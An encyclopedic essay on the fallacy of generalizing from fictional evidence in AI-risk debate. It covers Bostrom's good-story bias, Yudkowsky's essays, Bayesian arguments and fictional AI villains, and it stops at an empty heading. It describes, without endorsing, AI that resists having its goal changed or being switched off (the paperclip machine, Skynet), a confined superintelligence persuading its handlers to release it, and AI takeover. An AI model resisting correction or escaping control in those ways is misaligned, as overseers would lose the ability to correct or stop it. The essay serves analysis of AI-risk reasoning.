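# Generalizing from fictional evidence in reasoning about AI risk

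## Where the warning against fictional evidence came from

Generalizing from fictional evidence is the error of drawing conclusions about the real world from a fictional story, as if the story were an observation of how the world works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), named the error in the 2000s. His main example was how people talked about the future of AI, which they tended to picture with the help of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a related bias slightly earlier.

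Both men believed that advanced AI might destroy humanity. They thought films directed people's worry about AI at the wrong things, which made the danger the two men had in mind harder to discuss. They did not object to films making people worry about AI.

### Superintelligence, misaligned AI and AI takeover

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. His definition excluded Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which was good at only one game. It also excluded companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual could but do much worse than a single person in many fields, such as holding a live conversation. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence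 might take days rather than years. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea behind such a jump to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would then find further improvements and leave human intelligence far behind.

Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behavior differ from what its developers intended. In the 2000s, before the term became common, Bostrom wrote of "badly programmed" or "flawed" superintelligence, and Yudkowsky called the kind he hoped to build "Friendly AI". In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagined programmers asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem after accidentally making that task its highest goal. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In his 2003 paper,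 a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing the goal system and builds a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. The machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Neither machine hates anyone. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence would not lead either machine to a better goal, because an agent judges every option by the goals it has at the time. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it resists the change.

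In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that humans cannot win back. Bostrom expected this because he thought the first superintelligence would plan better than any human opponent and could invent technologies its opponents lacked. It might therefore be able to stop any attempt to interfere with its top goal. He doubted that confinement would help much, because a superintelligence on an isolated computer that could exchange only text with the outside world might talk its handlers into letting it out.

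### Why films filled the gap

In the 2000s almost nobody could check these ideas against real cases. No superintelligence existed, and the AI programs of the time were too narrow to go wrong in the ways Bostrom described. Engineers could not implement even the safety rules of science fiction. When the film *I, Robot* opened in July 2004, journalists discussed its premise, the Three Laws of Robotics, a moral code for robots invented by the novelist Isaac Asimov. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh University, commented in Protein's *Asimov's Moral Code For Robots* that the hard part was building something that would understand the laws, which was well beyond the state of the art.

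The largest dangers, by their nature, offered no past cases to study. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He pointed out that people learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but an existential disaster leaves no one in a position to learn from it. He added that people might not take such disasters seriously enough simply because they had never witnessed one.

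Scholars had offered little to substitute for experience. In an undated essay, *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote that academic discussion of anything beyond the near future seemed almost non-existent, although the public was keenly interested. His explanation was that it is very hard to say anything rigorous about the subject, and that academics avoided it so they wouldn't be mistaken for the sloppy wishful thinkers who dominated it. Most of the discussion therefore took place in science fiction.

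Even people who distrusted Hollywood's version of AI used it to draw attention to their own views. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins to work on Friendly AI. The day before *I, Robot* opened, the institute announced a website, "3 Laws Unsafe", that criticized Asimov's laws as a plan for real machines. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, its executive director, Emerson (2004), called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people". According to an encyclopedia article copied to a blog under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), the site drew wide discussion and a link from Slashdot, then a popular technology news site.

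### Bostrom and good-story bias, 2002

*Existential Risks*, which first circulated in 2001 and appeared in a journal in 2002, is mostly a catalogue of ways the human future could go wrong. Bostrom sorted them into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (humanity survives but never fulfils its potential), "shrieks" (an advanced civilization arises but realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (a slow loss of everything people value). In his rough ranking of bangs, he placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. The shrieks also include a superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals.

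Near the end, Bostrom discussed how to assign probabilities to such events and named good-story bias, the habit of rating futures as likelier because they would make a good story. Much of what people hear about the future comes from novels, films and television. If these shape their sense of what is "plausible and realistic", Bostrom wrote, futures that suit a storyteller will feel familiar, and people will overestimate their probability. He asked when the reader had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an end may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch, so few people film it and audiences come to think it far-fetched.

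Bostrom proposed that people who suspect this bias in themselves lower their confidence in dramatic futures and raise it in dull ones. He expected this correction to shift probability towards the risks that are hardest to turn into a story that sells, and possibly to raise the estimated probability of existential disaster as a whole.

He put all of this forward as a hypothesis. He called the evidence on how people misjudge risk "ambiguous". About three quarters of motorists thought themselves safer than the typical driver, but recent work suggested that the public's estimates of risk were close to rational. He also warned that even firm findings about personal risks would not transfer easily to human extinction.

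### Yudkowsky's talk and Hanson's post, 2003 to 2006

Yudkowsky had made similar remarks in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work from 2001. He wrote that a good outcome with AI might be a great moment in history but would not be a drama, and that only in Hollywood does someone disarm the bomb with three seconds left on the timer. He was advising engineers to aim to solve the problem with plenty of margin. He was still willing to use fiction, though, and in the same work he strongly recommended Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* to readers who wanted a concrete picture of life under a benevolent superintelligence, while saying that he thought most of the book was wrong. He also discussed how accurately films, including the *Terminator* films, had portrayed AI.

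The phrase dates from a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a wiki entry by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They do not identify the talk. That year Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Foundations of Order" at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization in California. He discussed intelligence that builds further intelligence, as a source of order distinct from evolution. It is unclear whether he used the phrase there.

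In December 2006 Hanson published a short blog post on the biases of science fiction. Most of it was a 1990 passage by John Cramer, a physicist and science fiction writer, on why good storytelling is incompatible with accurate prophecy. Cramer argued that a story needs conflict and tension, and that a technology with too much power spoils the suspense. Readers get lost if the setting isn't recognizably like the present, so most authors extrapolate from the present or the past and allow few radical changes. Characterization requires a small cast, whereas real revolutions involve thousands of key players. A character also cannot be much more intelligent than the author, which is a problem for anyone writing about a future in which enhanced intelligence may matter a great deal. Cramer judged science fiction writers' record as prophets to be unimpressive. Hanson added only that he would love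 to see a more detailed analysis along these lines.

### The October 2007 essay

Ten months later Yudkowsky published the essay that made the phrase known. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, opens with a scene he says he has lived through many times. He tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, and more than half the time the first thing he hears is that he must mean something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He answers that he tries to avoid the logical fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. Some people get it at once and laugh. Others defend the example and deny that there is any fallacy. Journalists did something similar in a politer form, he reported: they never told him that the future would be like the film *2001*, but they asked whether it would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*

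He credited Bostrom for the point that storytellers favor certain kinds of future and cited Hanson's post for the specific distortions. He added his own argument that a story would be the wrong starting point even if someone corrected all of them.

Much of the essay concerns what is lost when a conversation begins with a film, and Yudkowsky named four losses. The first was the idea that "artificial intelligence" covers more than one possible design of mind. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003, when he wrote that an AI need not have humanlike motives and might be content to serve, or might care only about paperclips. The second was the idea that the future depends on initial conditions, which for Bostrom meant above all the choice of the first superintelligence's top goal. Third, Yudkowsky feared that people would stop considering how powerful a smarter-than-human intelligence could be,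 and why its actions would be hard to predict. The fourth loss was "people taking the whole matter seriously and trying to do something about it". *The Matrix* made listeners think of robot armies, a long war and who would win. It also put them in a mood for entertainment, and they asked him for his amazing vision of the future.

Readers argued over the essay in the comments. In the thread *Will the future be like 2001, or will it be like A.I.?*, one reader attributed part of science fiction's appeal to writers who had got things right, such as Arthur C. Clarke with the geostationary satellite, because people remember the successes. The phrase then spread on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay today. Later posts listed under *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* include Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post on Orwell and the stability of dictatorships, so readers were soon applying the idea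 well outside AI.

### The 2008 chapter

A year after the essay, Yudkowsky (2008) presented the idea in an academic chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The chapter surveys psychologists' findings on systematic errors of judgment and applies them to dangers that could kill a large part of humanity. Yudkowsky based his account of fictional evidence on two of those findings.

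The first is availability, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The other is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number or idea they have just met. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. (Yudkowsky's chapter mistakenly gives the lower number as 15.) The participants believed, correctly, that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

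Yudkowsky suggested that if a glance at a wheel can do this, an entire book or television show should be expected to do much more. Reporters who brought up *The Terminator* knew that it was fiction, but they seemed to treat its events as something that had happened once and might well happen again. He now used the term "generalization from fictional evidence" to mean this "mix of anchoring and availability".

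In a footnote, Yudkowsky called Bostrom's good-story bias a related concept. Good-story bias leads a person to overestimate how likely exciting futures are, even with no particular film in mind, whereas a person who generalizes from fictional evidence reasons from an invented event as though it had occurred. Yudkowsky noted that fictional evidence usually consists of good stories in Bostrom's sense, but that not all good stories are presented as fiction.

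### Whether the warning is sound, and whether its authors kept to it

One question this history raises is whether the warning is sound. The answer depends partly on whether, as a matter of logic, a made-up event can ever count for or against a claim about the future. It also depends on facts about films and audiences that Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly assumed. Bostrom introduced his claim with "suppose", and Yudkowsky extrapolated to feature films from experiments with wheels of fortune.

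Another question is whether the people who gave the warning followed it. The early record is mixed. In the paper that named good-story bias, Bostrom cited Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as a well-known scenario of a world government that halts progress. Yudkowsky admitted in his 2007 essay that he had recently caught himself defending the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as if the man had existed. The question became more pressing in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues partly through parables and an invented story about an AI named Sable. That year another group of writers published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a narrative. Yudkowsky had supplied a standard for judging such work in his 2008 chapter, where he wrote that people who look for a bias only in some arguments become "that much stupider"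 with each new bias they learn to detect.

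## Why a story is not evidence about the future

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the odds you should give the claim after the observation are the odds you gave it before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

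Suppose someone gives a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that advanced robots are likely to revolt. She then notices that science fiction writers have scripted a robot revolt. If writers would do that with probability 0.9 whether or not revolts are likely, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and her belief stays at 5%. But writers might know a little about machines, and script a revolt with probability 0.9 if revolts were likely and only 0.6 if they were unlikely. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and her odds rise to 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%.

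An invented event can therefore be evidence in principle, and its strength depends on how far apart the two probabilities are. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky gave a reason to think they are close. Even the most diligent science fiction writers are storytellers first, and a robot revolt gives them a conflict to write about whether or not real robots would revolt. Nesov and colleagues included this in their definition of the fallacy, which covers statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

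Many films about robot revolts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because their writers copy one another. If ten such films each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and their writers had worked independently, the ten together would raise a 5% belief to about 75%. One reader commented on Yudkowsky's essay that science fiction draws largely on other science fiction. Also, once one film about a robot revolt has sold tickets, more will follow regardless of the facts about robots.

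The absence of stories about an outcome is just as uninformative. Bostrom pointed out that hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct. Screenwriters would avoid that plot whether or not such an extinction was likely, so the lack of such films is no reason to think it unlikely.

### A story follows one line

Yudkowsky thought that fiction would be a bad starting point even if someone corrected for every storyteller's preference, because "stories don't use probability distributions". In his parody of a story that does, Bob Merkelthud creeps aboard an alien spacecraft with the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters. The weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge. Scholars then disagree about whether a monster has already eaten him. Nobody would read such a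 story. A character may not know what is going on, but the author has to decide, even on details as small as the color of someone's earrings.

A reader objected that this was not what made science fiction unrealistic. The reader had once tried to write a story by the dice rules of a role-playing game, and the dice had served only to make the plot more surprising. Fiction, on this view, fails as a forecast because it does not try to be one. Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about what a story can state, however its author arrived at the plot. An analyst of the stock market must be able to give a 60% chance of a rise and a 40% chance of a fall. A novelist can roll a ten-sided die to choose between them, but the novel will still report only that the market went up or that it went down. (Another reader offered Mark Twain's "A Medieval Romance" as a rare exception. Twain gets his heroine into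 an impossible position and then tells the reader that he doesn't know how to get her out.)

The limit applies to a single story. Someone could write many stories with different endings and attach a probability to each. A commenter compared this to a technique in computer Go, in which a program judges a position by finishing the game at random many times and counting the wins. The technique works because every simulated game follows the rules of Go. Novelists have no such rules for the future, so a large set of novels would mostly reflect what novelists like to write. The commenter also doubted that science fiction novels were a good sample.

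### The 100-bit proposition

Yudkowsky argued that a specific possibility needs evidence before it is worth weighing. In *The Matrix*, machines keep humans in capsules and feed their brains a simulated world. He wrote that people who open a discussion by asking whether AI will do this are "jumping to a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence that would make it worth asking about.

One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so each bit doubles the odds. A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 to 1.3 × 10³⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Two more bits make the odds even, and another five make them 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. Nearly all the evidence is needed to raise one possibility, out of an enormous number, to the point where it is worth asking whether it is true.

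People usually trust a questioner to have grounds for asking. If a detective asks whether the gardener was at home on Tuesday, it is reasonable to suspect the gardener a little more. A question about capsules sounds similar, but a screenwriter singled out capsules while looking for a good plot. Yudkowsky listed the steps the questioner has skipped, including separating what one can predict from what one can't, widening one's margins of error and working out which questions are important.

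Even a firm "no" to the question of whether AI will turn out as it does in a film keeps the discussion on the film's scenario. Yudkowsky compared the journalists who asked him to choose between *2001* and *A.I.* to someone who asks whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Both questions leave out every other option.

Yudkowsky's figure of 100 bits is an illustration, not a calculation. The true figure depends on how much of the film is being predicted. The full plot of *The Matrix* is extremely improbable because every detail would have to come true. The claim that machines take control away from people leaves out nearly all of those details and needs far fewer bits, and a person who brings up *The Matrix* may mean only that. So the argument is strong against the plot but much weaker against the general claim, which could be probable even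 if every film on the subject is wrong.

### Films as past cases

Yudkowsky thought that people who had watched the *Terminator* films mistakenly treated them as a historical case from another planet much like Earth. When he asked them to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. To him, they sounded as if they were citing a war on Alpha Centauri or the fall of a fourteenth-century Italian city-state. He considered this a subtler mistake than taking the films for prophecy, and noted that viewers had not hidden in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war.

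Yudkowsky also suggested a mechanism: people form categories from fictional examples as they do from real ones. Someone who has seen three zebras expects the next one to resemble them, and someone who has seen three Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, expects anyone with a brain-computer interface to be cold and to walk with heavy mechanical steps. He described the Borg stereotype as "based on literally zero evidence".

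This is the weakest part of the essay, because he inferred what people were thinking largely from their tone of voice. A reader commenting on *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* offered one case that supports him, citing reports on the American broadcaster NPR that the television series *24* had influenced both military interrogators' methods and the public's acceptance of torture. If so, interrogators were learning from scenes in which torture works because the writers decided it would.

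But people also mention films to save time, and they need not think that the films prove anything. Another reader described the habit as "lossy compression", after the computing term for shrinking a file by discarding some of its content. Asking whether someone has seen *The Matrix* is much quicker than explaining the idea of a simulated world from scratch. The same reader admitted underestimating how much distortion the shortcut introduces, and planned to use it more carefully. Psychological experiments can test whether films distort people's estimates even when nobody treats them as precedents.

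### What an author's choice reveals

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. In a discussion of the "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good had proposed, someone remarked that Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much. The person cited Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the time travellers in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who did not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. He then realized that he was defending a claim about someone who did not exist. He could fairly say only that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might have had nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast.

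On the first reading, a novel is testimony about what its author thinks. Vinge was a computer scientist who wrote about superhuman intelligence for decades, so his opinion was worth having, but the novel is a poor guide to it. John Cramer had argued that authors cannot write characters much more intelligent than themselves, which would give Vinge a reason to weaken Tunç even if he expected brain implants to produce geniuses. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Vinge's essays and interviews would be better evidence, because he did not have to keep a plot going in them.

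George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a harder test because it has shaped what many people believe about politics. The novel describes the future as a boot stamping on a human face forever. In *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, Armstrong (2013) examined an argument that he had heard in several conversations and had made himself. It treats dictatorship as an absorbing state, one that a society can enter but not leave. According to the argument, democracies sometimes become dictatorships, but dictatorships end only in revolution, so if universal surveillance makes revolution impossible, tyranny will be permanent. Armstrong thought that people had picked up this assumption from Orwell and other dystopian novelists.

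Armstrong checked the idea of a permanent dictatorship against history. Robespierre's own colleagues deposed him, and the Terror lasted less than a year. The worst excesses of Stalinism ended with Stalin, Gorbachev opened up the Soviet system voluntarily, and most of Latin America's dictatorships gave way to democracies. Armstrong did not rule out a permanent dictatorship. He wrote that new surveillance technology might make a difference, and so might a world government, which would have no better-run neighbors to keep up with. He objected that people had accepted the idea without evidence.

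Armstrong's readers found weaknesses in the history. One pointed out that Stalin and Mao were extreme cases, so their successors would probably have been milder anyway, just as the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents. The states the two men built outlived them. Armstrong then asked for examples of long-lived regimes that got worse, and conceded the point when readers mentioned Stalin's rule a decade or two after the revolution. Another reader objected that Oceania, the state in the novel, is an oligarchy whose supposed leader may not exist, and that specialists in international relations already regard dictatorships as unstable. Several people called for a proper count of regimes, but nobody supplied one. The thread doesn't settle how stable dictatorships are, but it does show that an argument about the question needs real historical cases.

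Readers in the same thread also discussed Margaret Atwood's theory that Oceania must eventually have fallen, because the appendix to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes its language in the past tense. Whether Oceania fell is a reasonable question about the book, but neither answer is evidence about how long a real dictatorship would last.

Orwell's own forecast was different from the one that people take from his novel. In a 1946 essay about the political theorist James Burnham, quoted by the economics website Econlib, Orwell wrote that the Soviet regime would either democratize or perish, and that an everlasting slave empire would not endure, because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society". He may have grown gloomier in the three years before the novel appeared. But in the novel, O'Brien, a Party official, says the line about the boot to a man he is torturing, and one of Armstrong's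 readers suggested that O'Brien might only want to make his victim despair. Orwell's plain predictions were fallible too. Armstrong noted that Orwell had expected British democracy in its pre-1939 form not to survive the war.

### Fictional insight

Many people who accept all this still feel that they have learned something from novels. In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular writer on LessWrong, proposed that fiction can supply insight even when it supplies little evidence. He credited a single novel, Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, with several ideas that had greatly influenced his life.

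He distinguished evidence from insight by imagining a perfect reasoner, one that has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. Such a reasoner would still need evidence, because thought alone can't reveal which way a coin landed. It would never need insight, which is useful only to minds that have limited time and computing power and so overlook possibilities they could have worked out. One main form of insight, he wrote, is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given a real probability from the start.

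This fits with the 100-bit argument better than it seems to, because Yudkowsky worried about people who discuss only the possibility they saw in a film, while Wei Dai was describing someone who adds a possibility to a list and then has to find out how probable it is. One commenter went further and suggested that having a hypothesis in mind is slight evidence for it, because somebody must have done some thinking to produce it. That may be true of ideas in general, but it is less convincing for ideas from films, where most of the thinking went into whether the idea would entertain.

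Fiction can prompt an insight that does not depend on the story, as Asimov's robots show. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay recalled realizing, with a chill, that a real machine obeying the second half literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells, because people come to harm by eating ice cream, climbing rocks and having children. Anyone can check this reasoning against the rule itself, regardless of Asimov's plots or whether his robots ever behaved that way.

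Another reader, commenting on Wei Dai's post, said that the killer robot in *Terminator 2* gave them an early idea of an agent that pursues a goal efficiently, which may later have helped them understand the idea of a mind without human motives. But the reader dismissed the plot, arguing that a real machine of that kind would have shot its target as soon as it had a clear view, or that whoever sent it would have sent a nuclear bomb instead.

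Insights from fiction can also be wrong. One commenter rejected an item on Wei Dai's list, arguing that even a thousand years of work by the best security experts would not produce computers that could stop a superintelligence. Another said that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had at first seemed to give them an amazingly useful perspective but had made them too paranoid. Wei Dai asked whether people could learn to separate the insights in fiction from the distractions, but did not answer the question. One workable test is to restate the idea without the characters and see whether any reason to believe it remains.

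One commenter wrote that in a sane world, people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis of what could happen rather than from novels. They gave Bostrom's paperclip machine as an example of the analytical approach and *The Terminator* as an example of the fictional one. The person they were answering agreed, but pointed out that most readers would never have come across certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

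### "That is just science fiction"

If robot films do not raise the probability of a robot revolt, they do not lower it either. In the earlier example, writers scripted a revolt with probability 0.9 whatever the facts, so the 5% belief stayed at 5%. A critic who counts the films against the claim because it is "just science fiction" would have to show that writers are more likely to script revolts if revolts are unlikely. Even if we generously assume this by reversing the other pair of figures, to 0.6 and 0.9, the ratio is two thirds and the belief falls only from 5% to about 3.4%.

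Bostrom's advice to lower one's confidence in dramatic futures differs from this mistake because he addressed it to people who suspect that stories have already influenced them. Someone whose belief rose from 5% to 40% after watching robot films as a child should return to 5%, but the films are no reason to go lower. The advice does not apply to a person who reached 40% by studying how engineers train AI systems.

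Critics still argue from the idea's origins in fiction. The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the AI industry's claims about existential risk to fiction and calls the anxiety irrational, "given that fiction is not science". She also sees it as an unconscious defense, in which fear of autonomous machines replaces responsibility for the industry's environmental and social damage. In July 2026 the blog West Coast Stat Views published *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, whose title refers to an Arthur C. Clarke story about a telephone network that becomes conscious. The post moves from the idea that AI will exterminate humanity to "techno-optimists" such as Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, and says their movement's main intellectual foundation is postwar science fiction, filtered through films, television and comic books. Either account could be right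 about where people got the idea and what purpose the fear serves, but that would not show whether the danger is real.

The charge became more common in September 2026, after a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected such predictions as "doomsday narratives" with no basis in science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He put the risk that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero, although weeks earlier he had advised AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). If the warnings had no basis, a listener should leave their estimate of the risk unchanged rather than lower it to zero.

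Huang also called the fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). Heffernan uses the same word, even though she attacks the industry that Huang sells chips to. But a worry can be correct even if it distracts people from other problems.

In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball made a more careful case in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argued that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on the public by exploiting a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, and that the real counterargument was about "the framing", not the probabilities. Yudkowsky himself made a similar complaint in 2007, about Hollywood scriptwriters rather than AI companies. Ball's argument is a good reason to ask who chose the question, but people still need an estimate of the risk after they have dealt with the framing.

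Ball also complained that journalists had hardly examined where the researchers' claims came from. The source matters for testimony in a way it doesn't for a film plot. If AI researchers would warn of extinction whether or not they saw a serious danger, perhaps because the warning makes their products sound powerful, then the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the warning is weak evidence. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and that he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising its valuation. Constantin also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and that his colleague Samuel Marks said more senior employees were generally more worried. Coxon's lost shares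 make it less likely that he was advertising. They don't show that he was right, since sincere people can share a mistaken argument, but they make his warning better evidence than the *Terminator* films.

*Handling Common Reactions*, from the campaign group ControlAI, advises supporters who hear that AI risk sounds like science fiction to acknowledge the concern, show what current AI can do, and give historical examples of "impossible" technology that became real. Current capabilities are relevant, at least against anyone who thinks powerful AI is a fantasy, but they don't establish that such AI would turn on people. The historical examples are much weaker evidence because they leave out the many supposedly impossible inventions that did stay impossible.

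*Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher's article in *New Scientist*, explains why researchers kept dismissing worries about AI risk. On entering the field, the researcher assumed that colleagues must have good reasons not to worry, but after ten years the reasons looked mostly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

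An argument's resemblance to a film can fairly be used as a hint about where the argument might be weak. The journalist Timothy B. Lee used it this way in his essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. He picked out the devices that science fiction authors use to make their stories coherent, and asked whether each one applied to real machine learning. One reader on the forum Tildes, where the essay was discussed, had expected another claim that an event in a film could never happen in real life. In *AI going rogue*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) likewise review the tacit assumptions behind existential AI risk. Critics who work this way have to say which assumption is false and why, so their opponents can answer them.

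## Human-like villains, winnable fights and well-timed crises

Bostrom and Yudkowsky objected to how writers of films and novels about AI give the machine the mind of a human enemy, let humans put up a fight, and time the crisis so that someone can still stop it. Each habit distorts the picture of AI because writers have reasons to follow it regardless of how real AI behaves.

These habits can lower people's estimates of AI risk as well as raise them. One way to estimate the risk of an AI takeover is to multiply three probabilities: that some AI comes to have aims that clash with human control, that people then fail to stop it in time, and that they lose the conflict that follows. Suppose a frequent filmgoer puts these at 50%, 20% and 20%, which gives 2%. Someone who has never seen a robot film might choose 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives 8%. The filmgoer thinks an AI is more likely to develop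 such aims, but thinks a takeover is only a quarter as likely.

### The human-like villain

A human-like villain is a machine that turns on people for reasons a person might have, such as hatred, resentment at serving them, a desire for freedom or fear for its life. Storytellers need such a character because an audience has to follow the enemy's reasoning and feel something about it. It would be hard to write a scene for Bostrom's solar-system calculator, which kills people without any hostility toward them.

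The habit encourages the false belief that a machine must be malicious, or at least conscious, to be dangerous. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) contrasts the malevolent AIs of pulp fiction with the indifferent ones that worry serious writers on the subject, and objects that critics often attack a film's plot as if it were the scientific hypothesis.

This belief can raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk, depending on what they think about machine minds. If they expect any clever machine to become conscious and resent its owners, their estimate goes up. If they are sure that machines will never feel anything, it falls to almost nothing, because they have ruled out the paperclip machine as well as the Terminator.

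The artificial workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, have human-like motives and rise up against the people who exploit them. The play introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, points out that people often read tales of slave rebellion as commentary on their own society, and that Čapek's play spoke to the turbulent industrial politics of its time. On that reading, the robots have human motives because they stand for human workers, and it is a mistake to treat the play as an account of how machines would behave. *The Matrix* (1999) also gives a machine human feelings. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulated world, tells a prisoner how much he hates the place.

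Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator* (1984), is a less clear example of a human-like villain than its reputation suggests. *The Singularity Controversy* calls it malevolent. But according to Goode, Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity to preserve itself, and Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, likewise describes a system that gains self-awareness and perceives humans as a threat. A machine without feelings could also conclude that humans are a threat. A paperclip machine can't make paperclips while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The misleading part of the film is that Skynet is a useful tool until it becomes self-aware.

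Critics disagree about HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Goode calls HAL a murderous psychopath, while *The Singularity Controversy* counts it among the "subtler and more rational" AIs. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) groups HAL with fictional AIs that work alongside humans and sometimes run out of control because of dilemmas over human orders. Arthur C. Clarke's novel supports this classification, since HAL is ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the crew it is supposed to help. The disaster therefore results from a design error of the kind Bostrom worried about, but the film presents it through a character who begs for its life.

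In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer built to prevent war takes control of the missiles and "imprisons humanity to end conflict", as *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) puts it. The paper attributes the same goal to VIKI, the AI in the film *I, Robot*, and to the robots in Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". These machines are early examples of misaligned AI because they do what their makers asked in a way their makers never wanted.

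Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), has a human face and wants to escape from the man who built her. Caleb, a young programmer, helps her, and she leaves him locked in the house, apparently to die. She shows no sign of hating him, but he is of no further use to her, and Goode describes her as indifferent to his fate. Of the machines in these works, she comes closest to the indifference that Bostrom described, although her wish to escape is a human one.

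### The winnable fight

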